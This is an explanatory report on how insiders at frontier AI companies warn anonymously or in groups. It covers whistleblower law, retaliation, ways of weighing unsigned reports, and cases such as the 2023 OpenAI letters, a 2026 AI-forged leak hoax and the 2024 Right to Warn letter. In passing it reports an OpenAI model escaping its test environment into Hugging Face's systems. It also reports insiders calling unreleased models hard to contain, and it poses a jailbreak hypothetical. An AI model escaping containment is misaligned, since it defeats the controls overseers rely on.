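# Anonymous and collective channels for insider warnings about frontier AI risks

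## Why AI company employees warn anonymously or in groups

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call these companies frontier AI developers. Since 2023, insiders (current or former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems or conduct) have warned several times that these systems could do serious harm, or that their employers were handling them carelessly. Some signed their names. Others wrote anonymously, spoke to journalists who withheld their names, or signed a joint statement with colleagues.

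AI developers test models before release and keep some for their own use. Until a model is released, insiders are almost the only people who know what it can do, which safeguards failed in testing and how managers responded. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind based their argument on this inside knowledge in the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

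The gap remained two years later. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Readers cannot examine the models, run the tests or identify the sources.

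Regulators are not much better placed to spot these risks. Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that the technology moves quickly and that few people outside the companies understand it or the culture around it. They note that in other industries, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures probably apply only loosely to AI, since an auditor can check a tip about fraud against a ledger, while a tip about a dangerous model may concern a test that only the developer can run. But regulators still depend on insiders, especially where there are few rules. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says that authorities in an under-regulated industry need what employees can tell them.

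### Whistleblower law and risks that break no law

Whistleblower statutes forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing protections tend to apply only if the worker reports on an appropriate topic and follows the established procedure. For private-sector workers in the United States, the appropriate topic is usually a breach of the law, a requirement that suits AI risks poorly.

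The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives a hypothetical example. A company's internal tests show that its model, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), will give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. If the release broke no law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect the employee. A newer California law, SB 53, covers some warnings of this kind, but only about risks above a catastrophic threshold.

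In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

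Lawmakers have another model in statutes that protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone broke a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to such statutes for federal employees, railway workers and all employees in Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI makes a decent argument against extending this protection very far. It warns that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its staff, and could protect someone who published dangerous technical details. Federal trade-secret law currently gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

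Legal protection may also be weakest for the employees most likely to find a problem. Safety researchers and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, report risks as part of their job. Ganz and Koch note that states differ on whether the law protects such "duty speech", so an employer can argue that a researcher was doing their job, not whistleblowing.

### What a named employee risks

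Retaliation means dismissal, loss of equity, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. Ganz and Koch also list punitive transfers, harassment, reduced duties, withheld promotions and threats of any of these.

Equity is an unusually important part of pay in this industry. Ganz and Koch, using self-reported figures, put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, or roughly $250,000 or more. Companies can sometimes withhold this equity. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened to do so to departing employees who would not sign a promise never to criticise it. Foreign employees who are dismissed can also lose their visas, and with them the chance to stay in the country and fight the case.

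*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases (the range reflects missing information), and 43–57% of the whistleblowers suffered career damage. These are famous cases in which the report succeeded, so the rates may not hold for whistleblowers in general, and none of the cases involves a frontier AI developer. Still, an AI employee deciding whether to speak has probably heard of cases like these.

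Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and everyone still at the company draws a lesson from it.

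### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reports

Employees who want to hide their identity can report anonymously or confidentially, and people often confuse the two. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but agrees not to tell others. The same warning can be confidential to one audience and anonymous to another, as when a journalist knows who a source is but withholds the name from readers.

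CIRAS, a British safety-reporting service for transport workers founded in 1996, accepts confidential reports but not anonymous ones. Its analysts need to be able to reach the reporter to ask follow-up questions, remove identifying details, and pass back the company's answer. This is a sound objection to unsigned letters but a weaker one to pseudonymous reports, which use a lasting false name, or a case number and password, so that the recipient can link later messages to the same unknown person. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, points out that a secure system lets investigators exchange messages with a reporter they cannot identify.

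Leaving a name off a report does not by itself hide who wrote it. Hansen writes in a draft privacy glossary for internet engineers that anonymity requires a set of people who share the same relevant attributes. For a report, this "anonymity set" is everyone who could have written it. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees. If a report quotes a speech they all heard, the set is 3,000. If it quotes a test result that only five people had seen, the set is five, or three if two of them were on leave that week. The set also depends on who is looking. An employer can narrow it using access logs and knowledge of who argued with whom in which meeting, but a newspaper reader cannot.

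Anonymity can also weaken a person's position later. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* notes that an anonymous reporter may have no document linking them to the disclosure. If their employer correctly guesses who they are and fires them, they must then show both that they wrote the report and that the employer knew. Transparency International says the law should fully protect anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified without their consent.

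Only four people (13%) in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. The share is probably low because the sample was drawn from famous people, as Beri and Baker say, and four cases are far too few to estimate how often anonymity fails.

### Four questions to ask of any warning

Four questions make it possible to compare an unsigned letter with a company hotline or a statement signed by hundreds.

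1. Is the author really an insider? Anyone can type "I work at OpenAI". Somebody has to check, and the check creates a record that could expose the author.
2. Can anyone check the claim? A warning that names a test, a date and a document gives an investigator somewhere to start. "Leadership does not take safety seriously" does not.
3. What protects the author? It may be ignorance of who they are, a recipient's promise, a statute or the number of people standing beside them, and each of these fails in its own way.
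4. Must anyone respond? A report that nobody has a duty to read can be perfectly safe and perfectly useless.

The second and third questions conflict, because the details that make a claim checkable also narrow the set of people who could have made it. On the fourth, Beri and Baker found that doubt about whether anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of their cases, about as often as fear of retaliation. That doubt has some basis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people.

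In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, describes a bad channel as a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and bury the matter. In a better one, the report goes at the same time to the whole board, a regulator and a technically expert body outside the company. He also describes a company that gives itself 30 days to reply, after which the employee may go to a journalist.

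### How far an unsigned report should move an outsider

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI companies.

Imagine 1,000 occasions on which a developer might be hiding a serious safety problem. The prior chance of one is 10%, so in 100 of them the problem is real and in 900 it is not. An unsigned report appears with probability 0.3 if the problem is real, and with probability 0.1 if it is not, because hoaxers, rivals and mistaken employees write reports too. That makes 30 true reports and 90 false ones. An outsider who sees a report should therefore believe it with a probability of 30 in 120, or 25%. The same counting covers other situations:

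| What the outsider sees | Occasions with a real problem | Occasions without one | Belief that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsigned report | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| One report, author's employment checked | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| Two independent unsigned reports | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Two people repeating one rumour | 30 | 90 | 25% |

Checking employment helps so much in this example because it cuts the false-report rate from 0.1 to 0.02 and leaves the true-report rate unchanged. In practice, the check may also deter employees with true reports. If it frightened off four of every five, their rate would drop from 0.3 to 0.06. Belief would fall back to 25%, its level without the check, and far fewer warnings would arrive, so a verification scheme that insiders do not trust can be worse than none.

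In this example, hearing no report lowers the estimated probability of a problem only from 10% to about 8%, because most real problems go unreported.

Checking that a person works at the company doesn't screen out false reports from employees who are mistaken or hold a grudge. A grudge is weak evidence that a report is false, though companies like to point to one. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to hold a grudge, and their reports all succeeded.

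The last two rows of the table differ only in where the second report came from. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains why this matters for a layperson counting experts, and his argument applies directly here. He multiplies two factors to get the combined weight of two agreeing opinions. The first is how many times likelier the first person is to hold the opinion when it is true than when it is false, which in the example is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3. The second is how many times likelier the second person is to *agree with the first* when the opinion is true than when it is false. For two independent reporters, the second factor is also 3, so the combined weight is 9 and prior odds of 1 to 9 become even odds.

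Someone who passes on whatever a colleague says will agree whether the story is true or false, so the second factor is 1 and belief doesn't change. The same holds for someone who repeats true and false stories alike 80% of the time. If the second person looks into the story a little, and backs a true one 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, the factor is 2 and belief rises to 40%. This is stronger evidence than a repeated rumour but weaker than a fully independent report. Barnett similarly concludes that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their agreement is worth one opinion.

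### Why numbers protect, and why nobody wants to go first

A joint statement is one text that several insiders sign. It protects them because a company can replace one researcher more easily than a hundred. Suppose management is prepared to lose two people over a letter. If four people sign, each has a one in two chance of being among them, and if a hundred sign, the chance falls to one in fifty. In practice, whoever drafted the letter and collected the names faces more risk than the last person to sign.

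Signing a group warning protects an employee only once others have signed too. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes this "first-mover disadvantage" in cases of sexual harassment and extends the idea to corporate whistleblowing. The first accuser faces the counter-attack alone, without knowing whether other victims exist or would come forward, although several often do once someone has started.

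The same problem can keep a whole research team silent. Suppose ten colleagues would each sign a warning letter once three others had. A letter with ten names would suit all of them, but none appears because nobody will sign first, second or third. They also can't easily discover that they agree, because asking a colleague "would you sign something?" already discloses the asker's concern, and the colleague may mention it to a manager. Anonymous signatures make it less risky to sign early. So does the remedy Ayres and Unkovic propose, an intermediary who holds each complaint until another one matches it.

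Joint statements give their signers this protection, but they are weaker evidence than independent allegations. Ayres and Unkovic point out that similar allegations are strong evidence when the people making them don't know of each other. Once the first allegation is public, later ones may be copies, or honest reinterpretations of events that the person had previously seen differently. Signers of a joint statement have all read the same text before agreeing to it. A hundred signatures show that a hundred people share a belief and will take some risk to say so, which makes it hard for the company to blame one disgruntled employee. The signatures are close to direct proof of widespread distrust if the statement says "we do not trust management to handle this". But the evidence for a claim such as "this model can help build a biological weapon" is still the test of the model, which ninety-nine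 of the signers may never have seen.

Extra names can also add evidence of the second sort. According to Goldman, this happens when the second person reaches the belief by a separate route, such as by running a different experiment, or examines the first person's reasons critically enough that they would have noticed a mistake. Either is possible inside an AI company, but Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, and colleagues in a small social circle hear the same rumours. Mills's two dozen sources could each have watched a different test go wrong, or they could all have heard about the same one, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

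## Unsigned letters and forged leaks, from OpenAI in 2023 to a hoax in 2026

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reasons. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and new directors were replacing most of the old board. Outsiders trying to learn what had gone wrong had little evidence except documents, or reports of documents, that seemed to come from inside the company.

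### A letter from "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees"

On that Tuesday, someone on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to a letter addressed to the board and signed "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees". So many people followed the link that the page crashed. Another person copied the text to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Elon Musk sent that copy to his followers, saying these seemed "like concerns worth investigating". Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with Altman, had released a rival chatbot earlier that month.

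In the letter, which Gizmodo printed in full, the writers accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of deceit and manipulation. They wrote that the company had dismissed people who questioned secret research projects, some just before Thanksgiving 2019. They also wrote that Altman had told IT staff to investigate colleagues, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and that staff turnover between January 2018 and July 2020 was around 50%. They asked the board to extend its inquiry back to August 2018, invite private statements from former employees and protect anyone who came forward.

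OpenAI could have checked several of these claims against its personnel records, which outsiders did not have. Gizmodo found no evidence that the letter was real and thought it might be a hoax, but also noted its "oddly specific details". Those details are weak evidence, because the writers themselves linked to two magazine articles about OpenAI's internal troubles, and an outsider could have learned some of them from the press. The writers gave an anonymous email address, so a director or reporter could have questioned them. They sent their thanks to the person who had copied the letter to GitHub, who still had no idea whether it was authentic.

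The letter lost force without anyone having to refute it. OpenAI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions, and Altman returned the same day. Musk's followers harassed the person who had copied the letter until that person took it down. Musk's support probably also made the letter easier to dismiss, since its writers listed Altman's grudge against Musk among their complaints.

In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Sutskever, testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, confirmed he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. This makes the letter's charge of deceit more credible, but it doesn't authenticate the letter, because the board had already complained in public about Altman's candour and a hoaxer would have picked the same theme. Confirmation of something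 an outsider could hardly have guessed, such as the Thanksgiving dismissals, would be much stronger evidence.

### The researchers' letter that no reporter saw

Two unnamed people gave a different explanation in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). They said several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery reportedly came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, the technology news site The Information reported on Q* but not on the letter. The system could apparently solve simple mathematical problems, which sounds modest, but the researchers may have worried about what the method could lead to.

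Reuters could not obtain a copy of the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply to its questions. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* compares this with a report in The Verge, whose single source said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the dismissal. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one.

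Counting sources does not help much here, because The Verge and The Messenger may have spoken to the same person, and Reuters' two sources may have heard the story from one colleague. Everyone involved could have been honest if the researchers drafted a letter but never sent it. OpenAI's public comment neither confirmed nor denied the reports. A spokesperson said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. One reader in the forum discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter* thought The Verge's denial depended on this statement, but The Verge also had an unnamed source.

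Only the supposed authors and the directors could have settled the question. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified about why they dismissed Altman. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, and McCauley said much the same, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These reasons are enough to explain the dismissal without a frightening discovery, though they don't rule out a letter.

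One insider's warning did reach the board. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with screenshots. The memo was far easier to believe and act on than the unsigned letter, because the directors knew who he was, could examine his evidence, and had the power to dismiss the chief executive. But it gave him much less protection, since the directors knew his name and a lawsuit eventually made him discuss the memo under oath.

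### An anonymous post about broken encryption

By 24 November, people were sharing a partly redacted document from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks. Its author posed as an insider and claimed that Q* had suggested improvements to its own design and could break AES-192, a version of a widely used encryption standard. Some people called the document the "QUALIA letter".

WinBuzzer's *Is OpenAI's Q\* AI Model a Threat to Humanity* (2023) reported that most people blamed a troll because the document had first appeared on 4chan. It cautioned against dismissing the document, since Meta's Llama model had also leaked there, but I think that comparison is weak.

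Anyone could verify the Llama files by downloading and running them, but the encryption document was only text. It mentioned TUNDRA, a real student project at the US National Security Agency, but the German magazine Der Spiegel had published a file describing the project online, so the reference did not require inside knowledge.

In principle, the AES-192 claim was the easiest of the November claims to test, because the test didn't require knowing who had written it. Anyone could encrypt a message with AES-192 and ask for the contents. No such demonstration followed. Today in the Markets attributed the claim to "some guy on 4chan" and answered it with "probably not".

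In an interview on 30 November, Altman said he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which believers could cite as support. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* points out that it isn't clear which leak he meant; he could equally have meant the Reuters story.

### Why the letter with 747 names worked

The most effective document of that week was a letter OpenAI's employees sent to the board on Monday 20 November. They warned that they might leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was reinstated the next night.

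The directors could take this letter seriously without taking any hidden fact on trust, because they could compare the names with a staff list and knew that Microsoft had offered to employ the whole team. If everyone who signed had left, 23 people would have remained. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* describes investors working for Altman's return at the same time, so the letter was not the only pressure on the directors.

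The threat was partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that staff did not want to join Microsoft, which they saw as bureaucratic, and feared losing money if they moved. But the directors could not have tested the threat without risking the company.

The signatures are harder to interpret as evidence about Altman. According to Fortune (2023), the signers complained that the board had given no specific examples of his alleged misconduct, so most were probably not judging the evidence in Sutskever's memo. They were also hearing another version of events. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

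Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to close in early December. Another Fortune (2023) report called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned, so even an employee who distrusted him had reason to sign if they wanted to sell shares.

Employees who didn't sign also risked being noticed, because a list with 97% of the staff on it identifies the other 3% to anyone with a company directory. A commenter in the forum thread *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared not signing to putting your name on a short public list of people who don't like the boss. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* repeats Business Insider's finding that some staff felt pressure to sign. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused,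 also described such pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. Thezvi suggests that many of those who refused had left within six months. They may have felt unwelcome or disagreed with the company's direction.

People who sign a joint statement are safer when many others sign too, but here the large number of signers also exposed those who had not signed. Early on Monday, signing meant defying the board. Once several hundred people had signed and Altman's return looked likely, signing was the safer choice.

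Sutskever also signed, weeks or months after telling the board that Altman was a habitual liar. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. His signature is therefore evidence that he wanted OpenAI to survive, but little evidence of whether he still believed his memo, and the same caution applies to the other 746 signatures.

### The food-delivery hoax of January 2026

None of the anonymous writers of 2023 had offered much supporting evidence. Two years later, a hoaxer could produce it on request.

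In early January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession, supposedly by a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company. The poster claimed that the company slowed down ordinary orders to make its priority service look faster, gave drivers a "desperation score", and hid well-paid orders from those who seemed ready to accept anything. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot on X drew more than 36 million views. Delivery companies had mistreated drivers before, so the story was easy to believe.

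Casey Newton, a journalist who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, wanted to break the story. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts how Newton sent the poster a contact address on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and got a reply nine minutes later. Newton promised to try to protect the source's anonymity but asked for proof of identity. The source offered an employee badge with the name blurred out, and sent a photograph of what looked like one from Uber Eats.

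Newton asked for more. The next morning he received an 18-page paper, marked "Confidential" and dated October 2024, with charts, diagrams and formulas describing the system behind the desperation score. It fooled him at first because it looked like many real AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

But the paper was suspicious because it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some that did not belong in a technical report. One section, for example, was about evading regulators. The paper also described plans to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. Meanwhile the source pressed Newton by mentioning other reporters who had the document and asking when the story would run.

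Newton asked to speak to a current or former colleague. "Not really," the source replied. Newton then uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark in images that Google's systems produce. Gemini's result indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. Newton asked for the source's name and a LinkedIn profile. The source said goodbye and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

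Other people found further problems. A former ridesharing engineer told Newton that companies write up their experiments in narrow reports and do not set out sinister plans in a single paper. TBPN's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026) reports that former Uber employees said there was no separate Uber Eats badge. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a Hard Reset journalist who had also received a fake internal document from the same account.

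Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the accusations. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), a DoorDash executive calls the practices "antithetical to how DoorDash operates". As far as anyone has shown, the denials were true, but a guilty company would have said the same, so they could not have exposed the hoax.

### What cheap forgery does to documents

Newton writes that for most of his career such a document would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Few people would spend weeks on a technical paper just to trick a reporter. A chatbot can now write one in minutes, and an image generator can make a badge in seconds. In the earlier arithmetic, false reports with documents attached have become more common, so a document is now weaker evidence that a report is true.

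This is especially awkward for AI companies' employees. The most useful thing they could leak is often a technical report on a model's behaviour, full of charts and specialist terms, and a document of that sort fooled Newton. Developers also publish long safety reports, and a forger can copy their style.

Forgeries take up reporters' time even when they fail. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now produce evidence good enough that reporters have to check it, leaving them less time for real leads. A company facing a genuine leak can also suggest that a chatbot wrote it.

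Forged leaks predate chatbots. Newton recalls the forged documents about George W. Bush's military service that CBS used in 2004, and the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, in which Russian military intelligence mixed real messages with fake ones. The Macron case shows that authenticating one page of a leak doesn't prove the rest is real.

### Which checks still work

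A match for SynthID, Google's watermark, is good evidence that the company's tools made or altered an image, but the lack of a match proves very little, because a forger can use another company's generator. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text are less reliable still. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* recounts how The Verge ran the Reddit post through several of them. Even a correct result would not have shown that the story was false, since a real insider might ask a chatbot to rewrite a warning so that colleagues cannot recognise the style. The change in style was more telling in this case, because the post was in fluent English while the same person's messages were full of mistakes.

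A former employee can often spot signs of forgery that a reporter cannot, such as a badge that doesn't exist or a report that nobody at the company would write. The source doesn't have to do anything more for this check, but the reporter must avoid showing the document to someone who will pass it back to the company.

Some pseudonymous sources earn trust through a record of correct predictions. WinBuzzer credits an X account called Jimmy Apples with an excellent record on AI developments. In September 2023 the account's owner announced that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Such a record suggests that the source has access to company news, but it is much weaker support for a dramatic claim that nobody can check. People also tend to remember correct predictions better than wrong ones.

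The strongest check is still a second person who knows the facts independently. A forger can generate another document in minutes, but inventing a colleague with a work history, former teammates who remember them and answers that hold up under separate questioning is much harder. For the same reason, a reporter gains a lot by learning the source's name and confirming it with people who worked there, even if readers never learn it. The source then has to trust the reporter to keep it secret.

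Many real insiders will refuse to give a name. Someone on a five-person safety team may be unable to name a colleague without exposing both of them, and may have promised their family not to give anyone their own name. Newton's request for a name ended the conversation with a hoaxer, but it could also have ended one with a frightened employee. The watermark and the engineer's review mattered because they were evidence against the documents themselves and did not depend on how the source behaved.

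## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had thirteen signatories. Six people from OpenAI signed anonymously, alongside seven others who gave their names and could answer questions. An earlier letter, sent to OpenAI's board in 2023, was signed only "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees", so readers had no name to check. The 2024 letter grew out of a dispute over the contracts that OpenAI gave departing staff to sign.

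### The contract nobody could mention

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly, and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of a company even if it is true and uses only public information. He understood that refusing would cost him his vested equity (shares he had already earned) within 60 days. He put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

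*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public on 17 May. People who signed the agreement promised never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed, and they could lose all their vested equity if they did either. Because almost everyone signed, the ban on acknowledging the agreement had kept it secret for years. Kokotajlo hadn't signed, so he could talk about it.

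Five days later Piper published leaked documents in Vox. OpenAI had given two departing employees seven days to sign, and pushed back when people asked for time to find a lawyer. When one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him he could not sell them. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can usually sell shares only at events the company organises. Anyone barred from those events may never be able to sell.

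Altman apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the cancellation clause, which he said the company had never used. But he had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that allowed such cancellations. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so this doesn't prove he lied, though it makes his account harder to believe. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices.

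Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that by 23 May OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Some of the releases were incomplete, according to accounts that thezvi collected. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was free to criticise the company but thought he still could not mention the agreement that had stopped him, so he wrote to ask permission. OpenAI's email to Saunders said only that it "does not intend to enforce" his agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it.

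### Thirteen signers, six of them anonymous

After Piper's first article, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo free legal help. Other people were already contacting Kokotajlo, and he referred those who felt the same way to Lessig. A week after the letter appeared, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, five more than the week before.

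Little else is publicly known about how the group formed, but the referrals would have made it easier for a worried employee to be the first among their colleagues to come forward. The employee could write to someone who had already taken the risk of speaking publicly, and then talk to a lawyer bound by confidentiality, without having to sound out colleagues.

The signers came from two companies:

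| Company and status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Ramana Kumar was a former DeepMind employee.

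The letter did not explain how anyone had checked the six anonymous signatures. Readers had to trust that the seven named signers would not invent colleagues. They had fairly good reason to, since the seven had careers in a small field, a journalist could question any of them, and exposure would have ruined them. The letter was also general enough to give the anonymous signers some protection. It contained no test result or meeting that only a few people knew about, so in principle any OpenAI employee could have signed it, although a manager trying to identify the signers would probably have started with Kokotajlo's friends.

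Not all thirteen signatories were complaining about OpenAI. Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and signed partly to show that the demands applied to every company. Ziegler, who organised the letter with Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2021 and told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, that he had not been afraid to speak up internally while there. The four current OpenAI employees probably had the most recent knowledge, but they all signed anonymously. Four is a tiny share of the 770 people OpenAI employed the previous November, but the organisers could hardly have canvassed the whole staff, so the number is weak evidence of how many agreed.

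The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign as employees. They could confirm that serious scientists shared the concern about AI, but not what happened inside OpenAI. Russell seemed to agree. In The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024), he calls the letter brave and effective "particularly as it's coming from the inside".

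### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish critics through their vested equity.
2. Provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
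4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In his commentary on the letter, Saunders sorts its four principles by the kind of information an employee wants to share. The first covers opinions and public facts. The third covers internal matters that would not help a competitor copy the technology, such as managers openly saying that they don't care whether a system makes fair decisions. Only the second and fourth cover all confidential information relevant to a risk, so their procedures are especially important.

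The letter does not define "verifiably anonymous". The phrase most naturally means that employees should be able to confirm, without relying on the company's word, that nobody can identify them. Saunders's example of a bad process, a phone line to one director who can tell who is calling, fails that test. The phrase could also mean that recipients can confirm that an unknown author works at the company. A good process would need both, and they are difficult to combine.

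In Saunders's example of a good process, the report goes to the whole board, any relevant regulator and a technical expert at a non-regulatory government body at the same time. A company that heard first could look for the author, prepare an explanation or quietly close the matter before anyone outside knew about it. Directors will also find the report harder to ignore if they know an outsider has it.

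Saunders also wants the independent organisation to be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it has received several concerns about an issue and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. This would ease the conflict between giving checkable details and protecting the insider, because only the experts would see the details. The public would hear the experts' judgement and have to trust it. The organisation would also have to keep the company's secrets. Saunders gives the example of an employee who fills a whistleblower form with trade secrets unrelated to any risk, hoping someone will leak them.

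### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle caused the most argument. The signers accepted that employees should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to warn the public until then. This gives a company a reason to build the process, since its staff can go straight to the press until it does.

Saunders's 30-day deadline for a reply works similarly. An employee who goes to a journalist after it has passed should still share as little confidential information as possible. Saunders contrasts this employee with one who ignores a working process and posts an angry thread containing the company's intellectual property.

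Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that teams will include people who may raise objections internally, but Achiam was mainly worried that staff might later tell outsiders what they had heard.

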